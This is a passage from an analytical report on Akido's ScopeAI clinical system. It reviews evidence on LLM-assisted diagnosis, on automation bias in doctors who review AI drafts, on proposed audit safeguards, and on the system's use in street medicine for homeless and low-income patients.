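Penda has also shown that a trial of this kind is practical. Its clinics enrolled about 600 patients each, on average, in 12 weeks. Akido would need 240 per clinic for the trial of 24,000 patients outlined earlier, although its specialty clinics may see fewer patients.

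### What happens when a person stands between the patient and the model?

An experiment at Oxford suggests that much can go wrong when a person uses a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave short medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants imagined they were the patient, named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search.

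The results for Llama 3 are the most relevant because most of ScopeAI's models in 2025 were versions of Llama. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99% of the time when researchers gave it the full text of a scenario, but in only 67% of conversations when participants described the scenario in their own words. When participants then gave their own answers, those using any of the three models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, which was less often than people without the models.

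Information was therefore lost both going into the model and coming out of it. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, most of them wrong, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

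Akido's approach should avoid much of the loss of information between the patient and the software. The Oxford participants chose what to tell the model, but in a ScopeAI visit the software asks the questions and an assistant makes sure the patient hears them. The assistant can rephrase a question the patient doesn't understand or notice when an answer doesn't fit the question. Patients also know their own symptoms better than volunteers know a scenario they have just read. AMIE also led its interviews, and its results with real patients were much better than those of the Oxford participants, although the two studies measured different things.

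Some of the loss would remain, because assistants can't recognise that a patient has left out something important if the software hasn't asked about it. They may also shorten a long question, skip an embarrassing one or accept a vague answer because other patients are waiting. If they change a question's meaning by rephrasing it, the software may misinterpret the answer. The Oxford participants had no assistant between them and the software, and a bad one could make the interview worse than having patients type for themselves.

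Before AMIE gives its assessment, it summarises the patient's account and asks them to correct any mistakes. In the earlier example, the man with chest pain would have had a chance to object when he heard that his tightness did not come on at rest. Public accounts of ScopeAI don't mention this step, but ScopeAI could add it by having an assistant read the summary aloud, which would take under a minute.

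Akido has a clearer advantage when the model's suggestions are used, because a doctor is much better equipped than a member of the public to choose among possible diagnoses. But Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. So a doctor's involvement reduces the accuracy lost at this stage but doesn't eliminate the loss.

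Akido could not settle the question with simulated patients. When the Oxford researchers had a language model play the patient in place of their participants, the model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. A better test would be to send actors with the same scripted illnesses to medical assistants and to doctors, both using ScopeAI, and compare the resulting notes. That would show how much the assistants' lack of training matters without putting patients at risk.

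### How close are these studies to Akido's model?

| Study | Model and date of test | Who talks to the patient? | Who decides? | Is a doctor present? | Was patients' health measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akido's assistant-led visit | Mostly Llama, some Claude (as of September 2025) | Medical assistant, with ScopeAI's questions | Doctor or other provider | Often not during the interview | No public results |
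| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE, real patients) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Flash; April to November 2025 | AMIE by text, then a clinician | Clinician | A doctor watches the chat | No, only the final diagnosis |
| Liévin and colleagues (AMIE, actors) | Gemini 1.5 Flash; reported March 2025 | AMIE or a doctor, by text | AMIE or the doctor | Not in AMIE's chats | No, the patients were actors |
| Zeltzer and colleagues (Cedars-Sinai) | K Health's own system, not a language model; June to July 2024 | Software by chat, then a doctor | Doctor | Yes, by video | No |
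| Korom and colleagues (Penda, first study) | GPT-4o; 2025 | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | No, but the officer is | Yes, in follow-up calls |
| Agweyu and colleagues (Penda, randomised) | GPT-4o; April to July 2025 | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | No, but the officer is | Yes, for 14 days |
| Bean and colleagues (Oxford) | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+; August to October 2024 | Nobody; participants type as if they were the patient | Participant | No | No, the cases were fictional |

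In all four studies with real patients, someone qualified to diagnose and treat spoke to the patient before deciding. The studies' reassuring safety results therefore don't apply to a ScopeAI visit in which only a medical assistant speaks to the patient. Google has tested a version of AMIE in which a doctor reviews the case afterwards, but only in simulated consultations.

The evidence is more favourable to the version of ScopeAI that Akido described in July 2026, in which a doctor still leads the visit. Clinicians in Boston found AMIE's output helpful in 75% of the 44 cases for which they had read it and returned a survey. In interviews, some said it let them spend the appointment checking information instead of gathering it. At Penda, clinicians with AI made fewer errors than those without it. These findings support giving a clinician an AI-written history or a second opinion, but not removing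 the clinician from the conversation.

The studies also could not have detected what may be ScopeAI's greatest benefit, which is that patients can be seen sooner. They compared AI with a doctor's care, or clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. Someone waiting four months for a cardiologist would otherwise have no visit during that time, so software that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still improve that patient's health.

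GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current system would probably produce better diagnoses and plans than these tests found. The Oxford result may not improve as much, because the models could already give the right answers in 2024 when they had the facts. A newer model would have to be better at getting those facts from people, which depends partly on who asks the questions.

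## Does a doctor's review catch the AI's mistakes?

In an assistant-led visit, the reviewing doctor is usually the only person trained to recognise a wrong diagnosis. If she misses a mistake in ScopeAI's draft, it will probably become a mistake in the patient's treatment. HIT Consultant reported in 2025 that the software lets Akido's providers care for many more patients "without compromising the quality of care". Whether that is true depends on how many mistakes the drafts contain and how many of them the doctors catch.

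People tend to accept a machine's recommendation more often than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. When MIT Technology Review reported on Akido in September 2025, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the concern that doctors who are not in the room may approve the AI's plans too readily. Akido replied that it trains its doctors against over-reliance and that it built ScopeAI to counter their blind spots. ScopeAI's list may well include a disease the doctor hadn't considered, but it doesn't help when the disease is missing from the list too. Akido's answer to Pierson therefore depends mainly on the training.

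Akido's arrangement makes automation bias more likely. The draft is fluent and looks finished. A doctor who handles four or five times as many patients has only four or five minutes for each. She can approve the plan with a signature, but if she disagrees she has to rewrite it and perhaps phone the patient. She also has to find warning signs in the text, because she can't see that a patient is grey and sweating. In a simulation of Google's "AI co-clinician", experienced doctors outperformed the AI particularly in physical examinations and in identifying critical warning signs, according to The Decoder.

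The note also contains only what the software asked about. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the reasoning of 17 models and found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations. The most common were ending the search for information too soon, settling on a diagnosis too early and sticking with a first impression. The models rarely invented information, which a doctor could check against the transcript. None of the errors was critical. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst, so the doctor's review could become much easier or harder when Akido replaces a model.

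### Do doctors resist wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

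Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice, and the gap was about 18 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with errors in the advice, the bad advice lowered accuracy in those cases by about 37 points.

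This is a problem for Akido's reply, because these physicians had training against over-reliance and more than 12 minutes per case. The training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The AI's advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a clinic would tolerate. More frequent errors can do more damage, but they can also make physicians more suspicious, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

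A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough estimate of how many AI mistakes doctors catch. It recruited 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

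The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Doctors were right in 48 of these cases (52%) before they saw the AI's answer, but in only 31 (about a third) afterward. Even the 52% is well below their overall accuracy, so the questions the AI got wrong were also hard for the doctors. A clinic therefore can't assume that doctors will be as accurate as usual when the software is wrong.

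Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, but older research is consistent with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. ScopeAI's "justification log" may therefore make a review quicker but less critical.

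Doctors also reject good advice. In the dermatology study, they failed to adopt the AI's right answer in 36% of the cases where their own was wrong. The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. It says this may be because experts tend to distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and because doctors who rely on AI for a task may get worse at it. Akido's reviewers might get worse at judging a patient's history if they seldom took one themselves.

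Akido needs its doctors to be both careful and fast, but using AI well may take longer. According to *AI Consilium*, a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but needed more time.

### Google's test of review after the visit

The closest published test of Akido's arrangement is in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The test used guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that was not allowed to give medical advice. g-AMIE interviewed patients by text chat, then wrote a note with a diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor who had not been present for the interview reviewed all of this later.

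The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It took a general history, then asked questions to decide between possible diagnoses, and finally asked the patient to confirm a summary. A separate part of the system checked every reply for medical advice before the patient saw it. The reviewing doctor had the full transcript beside the note and could edit the note and the message. She then either sent the message or requested a follow-up consultation.

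Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. British guidance expects physician assistants to manage half of the conditions and not the other half. The actors performed each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant from a group of 10 of each, and once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors. Both groups of clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Another 19 doctors then rated the notes before and after the reviewers' edits, as well as the final decisions.

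| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
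| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

G-AMIE did better interviews than the humans, and its reviewed cases got the best ratings. This supports Akido's view that software can prepare a case for an absent doctor. But Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans. Doctors learn to discuss possible diagnoses while taking a history, and nobody had trained them to take one by text without giving advice.

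On average, however, the doctors' edits did not significantly improve g-AMIE's diagnoses or plans. The edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. The independent raters also thought that the reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, although the reviewers had approved nearly all of the messages.

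This may be partly a statistical effect, because a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Reviewers and raters may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers had no specific training for the task, and some said in interviews that they wanted to contact the patient directly, which the system didn't allow. Akido's doctors can ask to see a patient, so they may do better.

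The review did catch some kinds of mistake. In one case g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Reviewers were consistently able to correct factual slips like this, probably because they had the transcript on screen. They also often added important tests or more urgent care. But g-AMIE's interviews had covered fewer than two thirds of the warning signs on the researchers' checklists, and the transcripts had no information about the rest. Even a good doctor wouldn't ask about every sign on such a list, so not every gap was a mistake.

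Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. Akido's claim of four times as many requires a saving of 75%. The saving might be smaller compared with an ordinary conversation, because typed consultations are slow. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the humans' cases, apparently because its notes were longer. The seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described editing as mentally demanding. Reviewers often shortened the notes by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses, but Akido presents such reasons as a useful feature of ScopeAI's notes.

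The study may also have understated automation bias. Reviewers didn't know which drafts came from the AI, so they couldn't trust a draft more because a computer had written it. Twenty doctors shared 180 reviews, while one doctor at Akido might have 80 in a day. The reviewers also knew researchers would examine their work. Google employees conducted the study with funding from Google's parent company, but they reported the review's weak results openly.

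### How many mistakes would get through?

Akido's accuracy threshold allows up to 80 drafts in 1,000 to lack the right diagnosis. The table shows how many drafts would be wrong after review. All its percentages are assumptions, because Akido does not appear to have published how many mistakes its doctors catch. The last column also assumes that reviewers change a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 1% of the other 920 drafts.

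| Wrong drafts that reviewers catch (assumed) | Mistakes caught | Mistakes remaining | Remaining if reviewers also spoil 1% of the right drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72 | 8 | 17 |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | 41 |
| 30% | 24 | 56 | 65 |

A doctor who reviews 80 drafts a day would get through 1,000 in two and a half weeks. If she caught 90% of the mistakes, she would approve about three wrong drafts a week. If she caught 30%, close to the result for the dermatology physicians, she would approve more than 20 a week. Many of these mistakes would be harmless. The table leaves out drafts that list the right diagnosis second or third but base the treatment on the first.

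Reviewers with a low catch rate can easily do more harm than good. At a 30% catch rate, they correct 24 mistakes, so the review makes the diagnoses worse overall if they introduce mistakes into more than 24 (2.6%) of the 920 correct drafts.

A single catch rate also doesn't show whether doctors catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose that half of the 80 wrong drafts misinterpret facts in the note and the other half lack a fact because nobody asked for it. If the doctor catches 80% of the misinterpretations but only 10% of the omissions, she catches 36 mistakes, or 45%. Of the 44 she misses, 36 are omissions. More careful reading would do little to fix those, but better questions or a short conversation with the patient might help.

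### What does a low correction rate mean?

Akido could easily count how often its doctors change a draft, but a low number could mean either that the software is accurate or that the doctors are inattentive. If 80 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and doctors catch 30% of them, they correct 24. If only 27 are wrong and doctors catch 90%, they also correct about 24. The correction rate is 2.4% in both cases, but 56 patients are left with a wrong diagnosis in the first and 3 in the second. Similarly, if the rate falls over time, the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped looking closely.

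A high correction rate is also hard to interpret, because many edits have nothing to do with safety. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, nearly all the drafts needed edits before clinicians could send them. G-AMIE's reviewers also made many edits just to shorten the text. Akido would have to count changes to the diagnosis, tests and treatment separately from changes in wording.

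### Which safeguards could outsiders check?

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out how attentive the reviewers are. Akido could occasionally insert a mistake into a draft, record whether the doctor corrected it, and restore the original before anyone acted on the altered version. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. If doctors caught 30 of 100 planted errors and corrected 24 of 1,000 real drafts, about 80 of those 1,000 drafts would actually be wrong. That 30% catch rate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, so some should remove an important question and its answer from both the transcript and the note.

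A blind second review would measure the mistakes that remain after a doctor has reviewed and signed ScopeAI's draft. For a random sample of patients, another doctor would make a diagnosis without seeing the draft or the first doctor's decision. The second doctor should speak to the patient, because information missing from the note would otherwise be missing from both reviews. Spending 20 minutes on each of these reviews, for one patient in 50, would add 32 minutes of work for every 80 patients. When the two doctors disagreed, later test results could often show which one was right.

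Akido could also have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see ScopeAI's. The dermatology physicians did this and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong, so it doesn't prevent automation bias. But Akido would have a record of every changed diagnosis to compare with the patient's outcome. The order may matter less for accuracy than expected. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. If ScopeAI revises its list after the doctor has answered, it should not have access to her answer, because language models tend to agree with opinions they are shown.

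A limit on cases per hour would be the easiest safeguard to verify, using the times at which doctors open and sign notes. A doctor who reviews 80 cases in 400 minutes handles 12 an hour. A limit of six would give her 10 minutes per case and still let her handle twice as many patients as in an ordinary clinic. Nobody knows the right limit, but planting errors and measuring what share of them doctors catch at different speeds could help find it.

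Akido could also publish the conditions under which a doctor must speak to the patient. In the Boston study of AMIE, the doctor watching each chat had safety criteria for stepping in, according to Google Research. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's cases said they would always want to verify certain warning signs and examination findings themselves. For Akido's cardiology clinics, the list would obviously include chest pain at rest. A written rule would also spare a tired doctor from deciding whether a case needs a phone call.

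Akido may already do some of these things, but it does not appear to have published a catch rate, a limit on cases, or the content of its training against over-reliance.

### What can the advisory council do?

The AI Clinical Advisory Council that Akido announced in July 2026 could ask for this evidence. According to Healthcare Innovation, it oversees Akido's "AI systems and protocols", which should include the doctor's review. MedTech Spectrum says the council's purpose is to support the development of Akido's AI-enabled model. A council could do both, but helping to develop a system would make it harder to judge that system impartially.

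Akido has described the kinds of people on the council but does not appear to have named any members. It is also not publicly known who appoints or pays them, or whether they can inspect individual cases, publish without Akido's approval or stop a clinic from using ScopeAI. No report or recommendation from the council seems to be public as of early December 2026. The council was only four months old then, so the lack of a report means little, but Akido had enough time to name the members.

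Akido's older ethics council is a limited precedent. Akido announced it in August 2024, with founding members from Caltech's Merkin Institute for Translational Research and a surgical innovation centre at USC (Akido, 2024). Its task was to write industry-wide standards for using AI in hospitals and other health institutions, not to check Akido's own clinics. Akido itself came out of USC, so the council was not entirely separate from the company's origins. The standards do not seem to have been published in the two years since.

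The new council would have real influence if it could see each clinic's results from planted errors and blind reviews, publish them, and pause the expansion where doctors were missing too many of the AI's mistakes. Insurance executives on the council may be particularly interested in those results, because their companies pay for the treatment when a review fails.

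## What does it mean for homeless and low-income patients?

Having a doctor review a visit afterwards is easiest to defend when the patient would otherwise see no doctor, as is true of many homeless people in Los Angeles. In a University of California, San Francisco survey reported by LAist, only 39% of homeless Californians said they had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had needed medical care in the previous six months but failed to get it. Few clinicians were going out to find them, either. The California Health Care Foundation (2023) identified 25 street medicine programmes in the state, most in Los Angeles County or the San Francisco Bay Area.

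### How does the street programme work?

Akido's street programme seems to have begun without AI interviews. *Building Health Access for People Experiencing Homelessness*, a profile from the Center for Health Care Strategies, describes a two-year pilot but does not mention ScopeAI. Akido ran the pilot with HOPICS, a homeless services agency whose outreach workers already knew people in South Los Angeles. Akido first supplied a part-time provider, mostly by telehealth, and later added a full-time doctor certified in addiction medicine. The doctor treated people where they lived and documented their disabilities so they could claim benefits. One patient, who used a wheelchair after several strokes and lived in a motorhome with his family, stopped using methamphetamine within weeks of starting medication.

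With ScopeAI, a caseworker or community health worker conducts the first interview from an iPad, and a doctor approves or rejects the plan later. Steven Hochman, a doctor in the programme, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that patients could get addiction medication within 24 hours this way. Speed matters because someone who is ready to start treatment may move or change their mind within a week. Eight in ten of the people Akido treats on the street have a substance use disorder, according to Fierce Healthcare. Medication for opioid addiction substantially reduces illness and death.

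Akido has also said it can start this medication within four hours of first contact. In February 2026, Akido's Matt Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that prescriptions took about 24 hours, so four hours may be the best case. Either is much better than waiting days or weeks for an appointment. But the pilot's doctor was already prescribing addiction medication, partly by telehealth, so ScopeAI may account for only part of the improvement.

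Jocelyn Dee, a street medicine physician who uses ScopeAI, described a different benefit to MedTech Spectrum. When a patient has "no chart and no fixed address", she has to build the whole history on the spot, often with no privacy. A thorough set of questions is particularly useful then, because she has no old record to check for anything she forgot to ask. The history still depends on what the patient can remember and is willing to say where neighbours might overhear.

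Medi-Cal pays for the programme through CalAIM, a state reform that extends coverage to needs such as housing and food. One CalAIM benefit, Enhanced Care Management, gives high-risk patients a care manager, and two Medi-Cal plans have contracted with Akido to pay for its providers' time under this benefit. Emma Mayerson, who runs the non-profit Future Communities Institute, told Healthcare Innovation that very few care models using CalAIM have become financially sustainable at scale, and that the paperwork is a huge burden. ScopeAI could therefore help a street team stay financially viable by writing the team's records, even if the software's diagnoses were no better than anyone else's.

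In 2026, Mayerson's Future Communities Institute brought Akido together with two Bay Area organisations. Five Keys runs shelters, and ReImagine Freedom works with women who are or have been in jail or prison, many of whom distrust doctors because jail or prison staff ignored their complaints. The partners were preparing to treat up to 10,000 people. In its January announcement, the institute called Akido's model "proven", although it was still helping to design the framework for evaluating the model. No results from the Bay Area seem to be public as of early December 2026.

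### What do the published figures measure?

Akido and its executives have given several figures for the street programme, and they don't fit together well.

| Measure | January–February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department use | Down 40% "in some areas" (Fierce Healthcare) | Down 55% (Pennic) |
| Patients seen on the first day | 65% see a provider on the day they enrol (Healthcare Innovation) | 53% "same-day care access" (Pennic) |
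| Patients who stay in care | 70% at six months (Fierce Healthcare); over 67%, no period given (Healthcare Innovation) | None found |
| Doctor's caseload | About 350, up from 200 (LAist) | None found |
| Patients seen per provider | 2.5 to 3 times as many as before (Healthcare Innovation) | None found |

The same-day figures for February and July probably have different definitions. "Care access" might mean a prescription or a conversation with an outreach worker, and the day might start at first contact or at enrolment. If the figures do measure the same thing, access got worse between those months, perhaps because the programme was growing. Even 53% would be a good result for people who usually wait weeks, but there is no published figure for how many got same-day care before ScopeAI.

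The caseload increase from 200 to 350 patients is 75%, which is smaller than Akido's general claim that doctors can see four to five times as many patients. Siegler's figure of 2.5 to 3 times could also be right if each patient now has more visits. He said patients average 2.2 visits a month, which for 350 patients is about 35 visits every working day. A doctor can't visit 35 tents in a day, so outreach workers must be conducting most of these visits, or the doctor must be joining by video.

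The 55% fall in emergency department use is the most impressive figure and the hardest to interpret. Pennic reports it without a baseline, a period or a comparison group, none of which seems to be public elsewhere. It isn't clear whether Akido counted visits to every hospital or only those it knew about. Patients who move to another county, go to jail or die also stop visiting local emergency departments. About 30% of patients leave the programme within six months. They may be the worst off, so leaving them out would probably make the result look better.

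### Would emergency visits have fallen anyway?

People often join a programme like this in a crisis, after an overdose or a run of hospital visits. Many would have used less care the following year even without help, because crises tend to pass. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a programme enrols 100 people who each made five emergency visits last year. Seventy of them had an unusually bad year and normally make one visit. The other 30 make five visits every year. Even if the programme does nothing, the total falls from 500 visits to 220 the next year.

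| | Visits in the year before | Visits in the year after, with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people in a temporary crisis | 350 | 70 |
| 30 people with lasting problems | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 500 | 220 (down 56%) |

Now suppose the programme does prevent a quarter of the visits that would have happened. The total falls to 165, and the programme can truthfully report a 67% reduction, though it prevented only 55 visits out of the total drop of 335. Only a comparison with similar people outside the programme would show how much of the drop it caused. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (2026) describes the same error in programmes for heart disease. A vendor enrols people who have just had a heart attack, compares their costs with the previous year's, and takes credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

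A trial in Camden, New Jersey, shows how large the effect can be. The Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit people who had just left hospital and had at least one other admission in the previous six months. Researchers randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports that 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of the others. The adjusted difference was 0.82 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from about 6 points better to nearly 8 points worse. A before-and-after comparison of the programme's patients alone suggested a fall of 38 percentage points in admissions, but admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group.

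Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, later found that patients who participated more in the programme had fewer readmissions, at least at 30 and 90 days. Some of these researchers worked for the Camden Coalition. The programme may have helped the people it reached, but this finding is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because patients who keep appointments may differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to measure.

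A December 2025 policy brief from UCLA CTSI, a medical research institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, evaluated the Los Angeles County health department's version of Enhanced Care Management, the benefit under which Akido has contracts. Among 9,788 people who enrolled, average emergency visits fell 36%, from 1.50 in the year before to 0.96 in the year after. Among 11,203 eligible people who never received the programme, because they declined or staff never managed to engage them, average visits fell 57%, from 1.62 to 0.70, slightly more than the reduction Akido reports.

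The researchers say this finding is hard to interpret. They used only the county's own records, so they may have missed visits to other hospitals by people who didn't enrol. The enrolled patients also had more chronic illness (42% had diabetes, compared with 13% of the others), which could have kept their visits higher. Only about a third of those screened in each group had ever reported being homeless. The comparison shows that a 55% fall could appear in Los Angeles records without any help from a care programme or ScopeAI, but it doesn't show that Akido's programme failed.

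Akido may well have done better than Camden. The Camden team mainly coordinated other people's services, whereas Akido prescribes addiction medication, which has good evidence behind it. Treating an infected wound in a tent can also save a trip to hospital. But other street programmes report large reductions too. USC Street Medicine, whose clinicians visit patients in person, says hospitalisations fell by more than 70%. MLKCH, a community hospital in South Los Angeles, reports a 21% fall in emergency readmissions among its street patients. Like Akido's, these figures come from the programmes themselves, and they measure different things. Even if Akido's street programme caused the whole 55%, the outreach workers, the medicines and the addiction doctor could account for most of it.

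### Is it a lesser kind of care?

In January 2026 Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician who directs the organisation Health Justice, criticised Akido's model in the Guardian. They argued that poor patients are getting inferior care and that biased software will harm people whom medicine already serves badly. "We should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes," they wrote, as quoted by LAist.

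Brett Feldman, the director of USC's street programme, gives clinical reasons for having a doctor on the street. After prescribing an oral drug for his patient with scabies, who had no shower, he had to decide how to provide a second dose, due a week later. He could hand it over at once and hope nobody stole it, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find the patient again. Feldman doubts that a doctor who had never seen where the patient lived could make that choice. Mistakes are also harder to correct on the street, because a patient who reacts badly to a drug may have no easy way to contact the doctor.

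However, an outreach worker who visits the same encampment every week might know more about this than a doctor. The worker could tell the doctor whether a patient tends to lose things and where to find the patient next Thursday. Steve Good, who runs Five Keys, thinks a worker with ScopeAI will have more time to form a bond than a doctor rushing to the next patient. This would help with Feldman's problem only if the worker's own knowledge reached the doctor along with the patient's answers. It is not public whether ScopeAI's note has a place for that knowledge.

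Akido's chief executive, Prashant Samant, had already addressed the charge of unequal care in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. He said that insurance rules caused the difference between patients and that Akido did not intend it. He also said that patients could have an ordinary appointment if they were willing to wait a long time for it.

The first part of his answer is only half right, because Medi-Cal's rules allow a doctor to approve some plans without speaking to the patient but don't forbid the conversation. Akido could give every Medi-Cal patient the same call that a privately insured patient gets. By the earlier arithmetic, a five-minute call would halve the number of patients a doctor could handle, but she would still see twice the usual number. Some street patients may already get such a call. Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that ScopeAI's record lets the physician have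 a "more informed" conversation with the patient, though he didn't say how often these conversations take place.

The offer of an ordinary appointment helps some patients more than others. A retired driver with stable angina and a telephone can weigh a ScopeAI visit tomorrow against seeing a cardiologist in three months, but someone in withdrawal under a bridge can't. Akido also influences the wait, because it decides how many of its doctors' hours go to ordinary appointments and how many to reviewing notes. If it moved most of them to reviews, the wait for a doctor would grow and ScopeAI would look better by comparison. Publishing the waiting times for both kinds of visit at each clinic would show whether patients have a reasonable choice. Patients also need to know they have a choice, which depends on what staff tell them about the AI.

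### How might bias affect ScopeAI?

Much of the older evidence of bias concerns software that reads scans. LAist mentions a 2024 study in which AI was more likely to misdiagnose breast cancer in Black women than in white women. This appears to be a study in the journal Radiology of nearly 5,000 women whose scans showed no cancer. The software raised more false alarms for Black women, which can lead to needless worry and tests, but the study could not show whether it missed more of their cancers. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), writing in Nature Medicine, found that models reading chest X-rays made the more dangerous error of labeling ill patients as healthy, and did so more often if the patients were Black, Hispanic, female or on Medicaid.

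ScopeAI works with conversation, so tests of language models are more relevant. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was described as Black or homeless. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients with high incomes, and often only basic tests or none for those with low or middle incomes. Similar bias in ScopeAI could lead Akido's patients to get treatment they don't need or miss tests that a richer person would get.

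Hiding a patient's circumstances from the software isn't a simple remedy, because they sometimes should affect treatment. Feldman changed his prescription because his patient was homeless, and he was right to. But homelessness alone is no reason to skip a scan for a suspected stroke. Akido could test for unjustified differences by taking real transcripts, changing the patient's race, income or housing, and asking doctors whether each resulting change in the plan made medical sense.

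Speech recognition is another possible source of bias, because ScopeAI works from a transcript. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial systems, which got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Such systems have improved a great deal since then, but it is hard to record clear speech in an encampment beside a freeway, and missing teeth, withdrawal or a stroke can make speech harder to transcribe.

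Akido told CalMatters that ScopeAI's first three suggestions include the correct diagnosis 99% of the time, well above the company's own 92% threshold. The article doesn't include the number of cases or how Akido established the correct diagnosis. An average this high can also hide poor results for a small group. If ScopeAI were right for only 80% of a group that made up 5% of patients, and right for everyone else, its overall score would still be 99%. Akido would have to publish separate scores by race, language and housing status to rule this out.

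Human doctors are biased too, and that is part of Akido's case. ReImagine Freedom's clients learned their distrust of medicine from people rather than software. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California Health Care Foundation investment fund, told CalMatters that AI could be less racially biased than human doctors, depending on how developers build it. She also warned that a system that worked well in Los Angeles might do worse in the Bay Area. That is a good reason to recheck the results in each new place, even if the software hasn't changed.

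### No care, or a doctor's care?

Goodridge and Blackstock compare ScopeAI with a doctor's visit, and Samant compares it with waiting. Each comparison is fair for some patients. For a person who has had no care for years, an outreach worker with an iPad and a remote doctor is very probably an improvement, especially if it leads to addiction medication the next day. But a patient who used to see one of Akido's street doctors, and now mostly sees an outreach worker, has lost time with a doctor.

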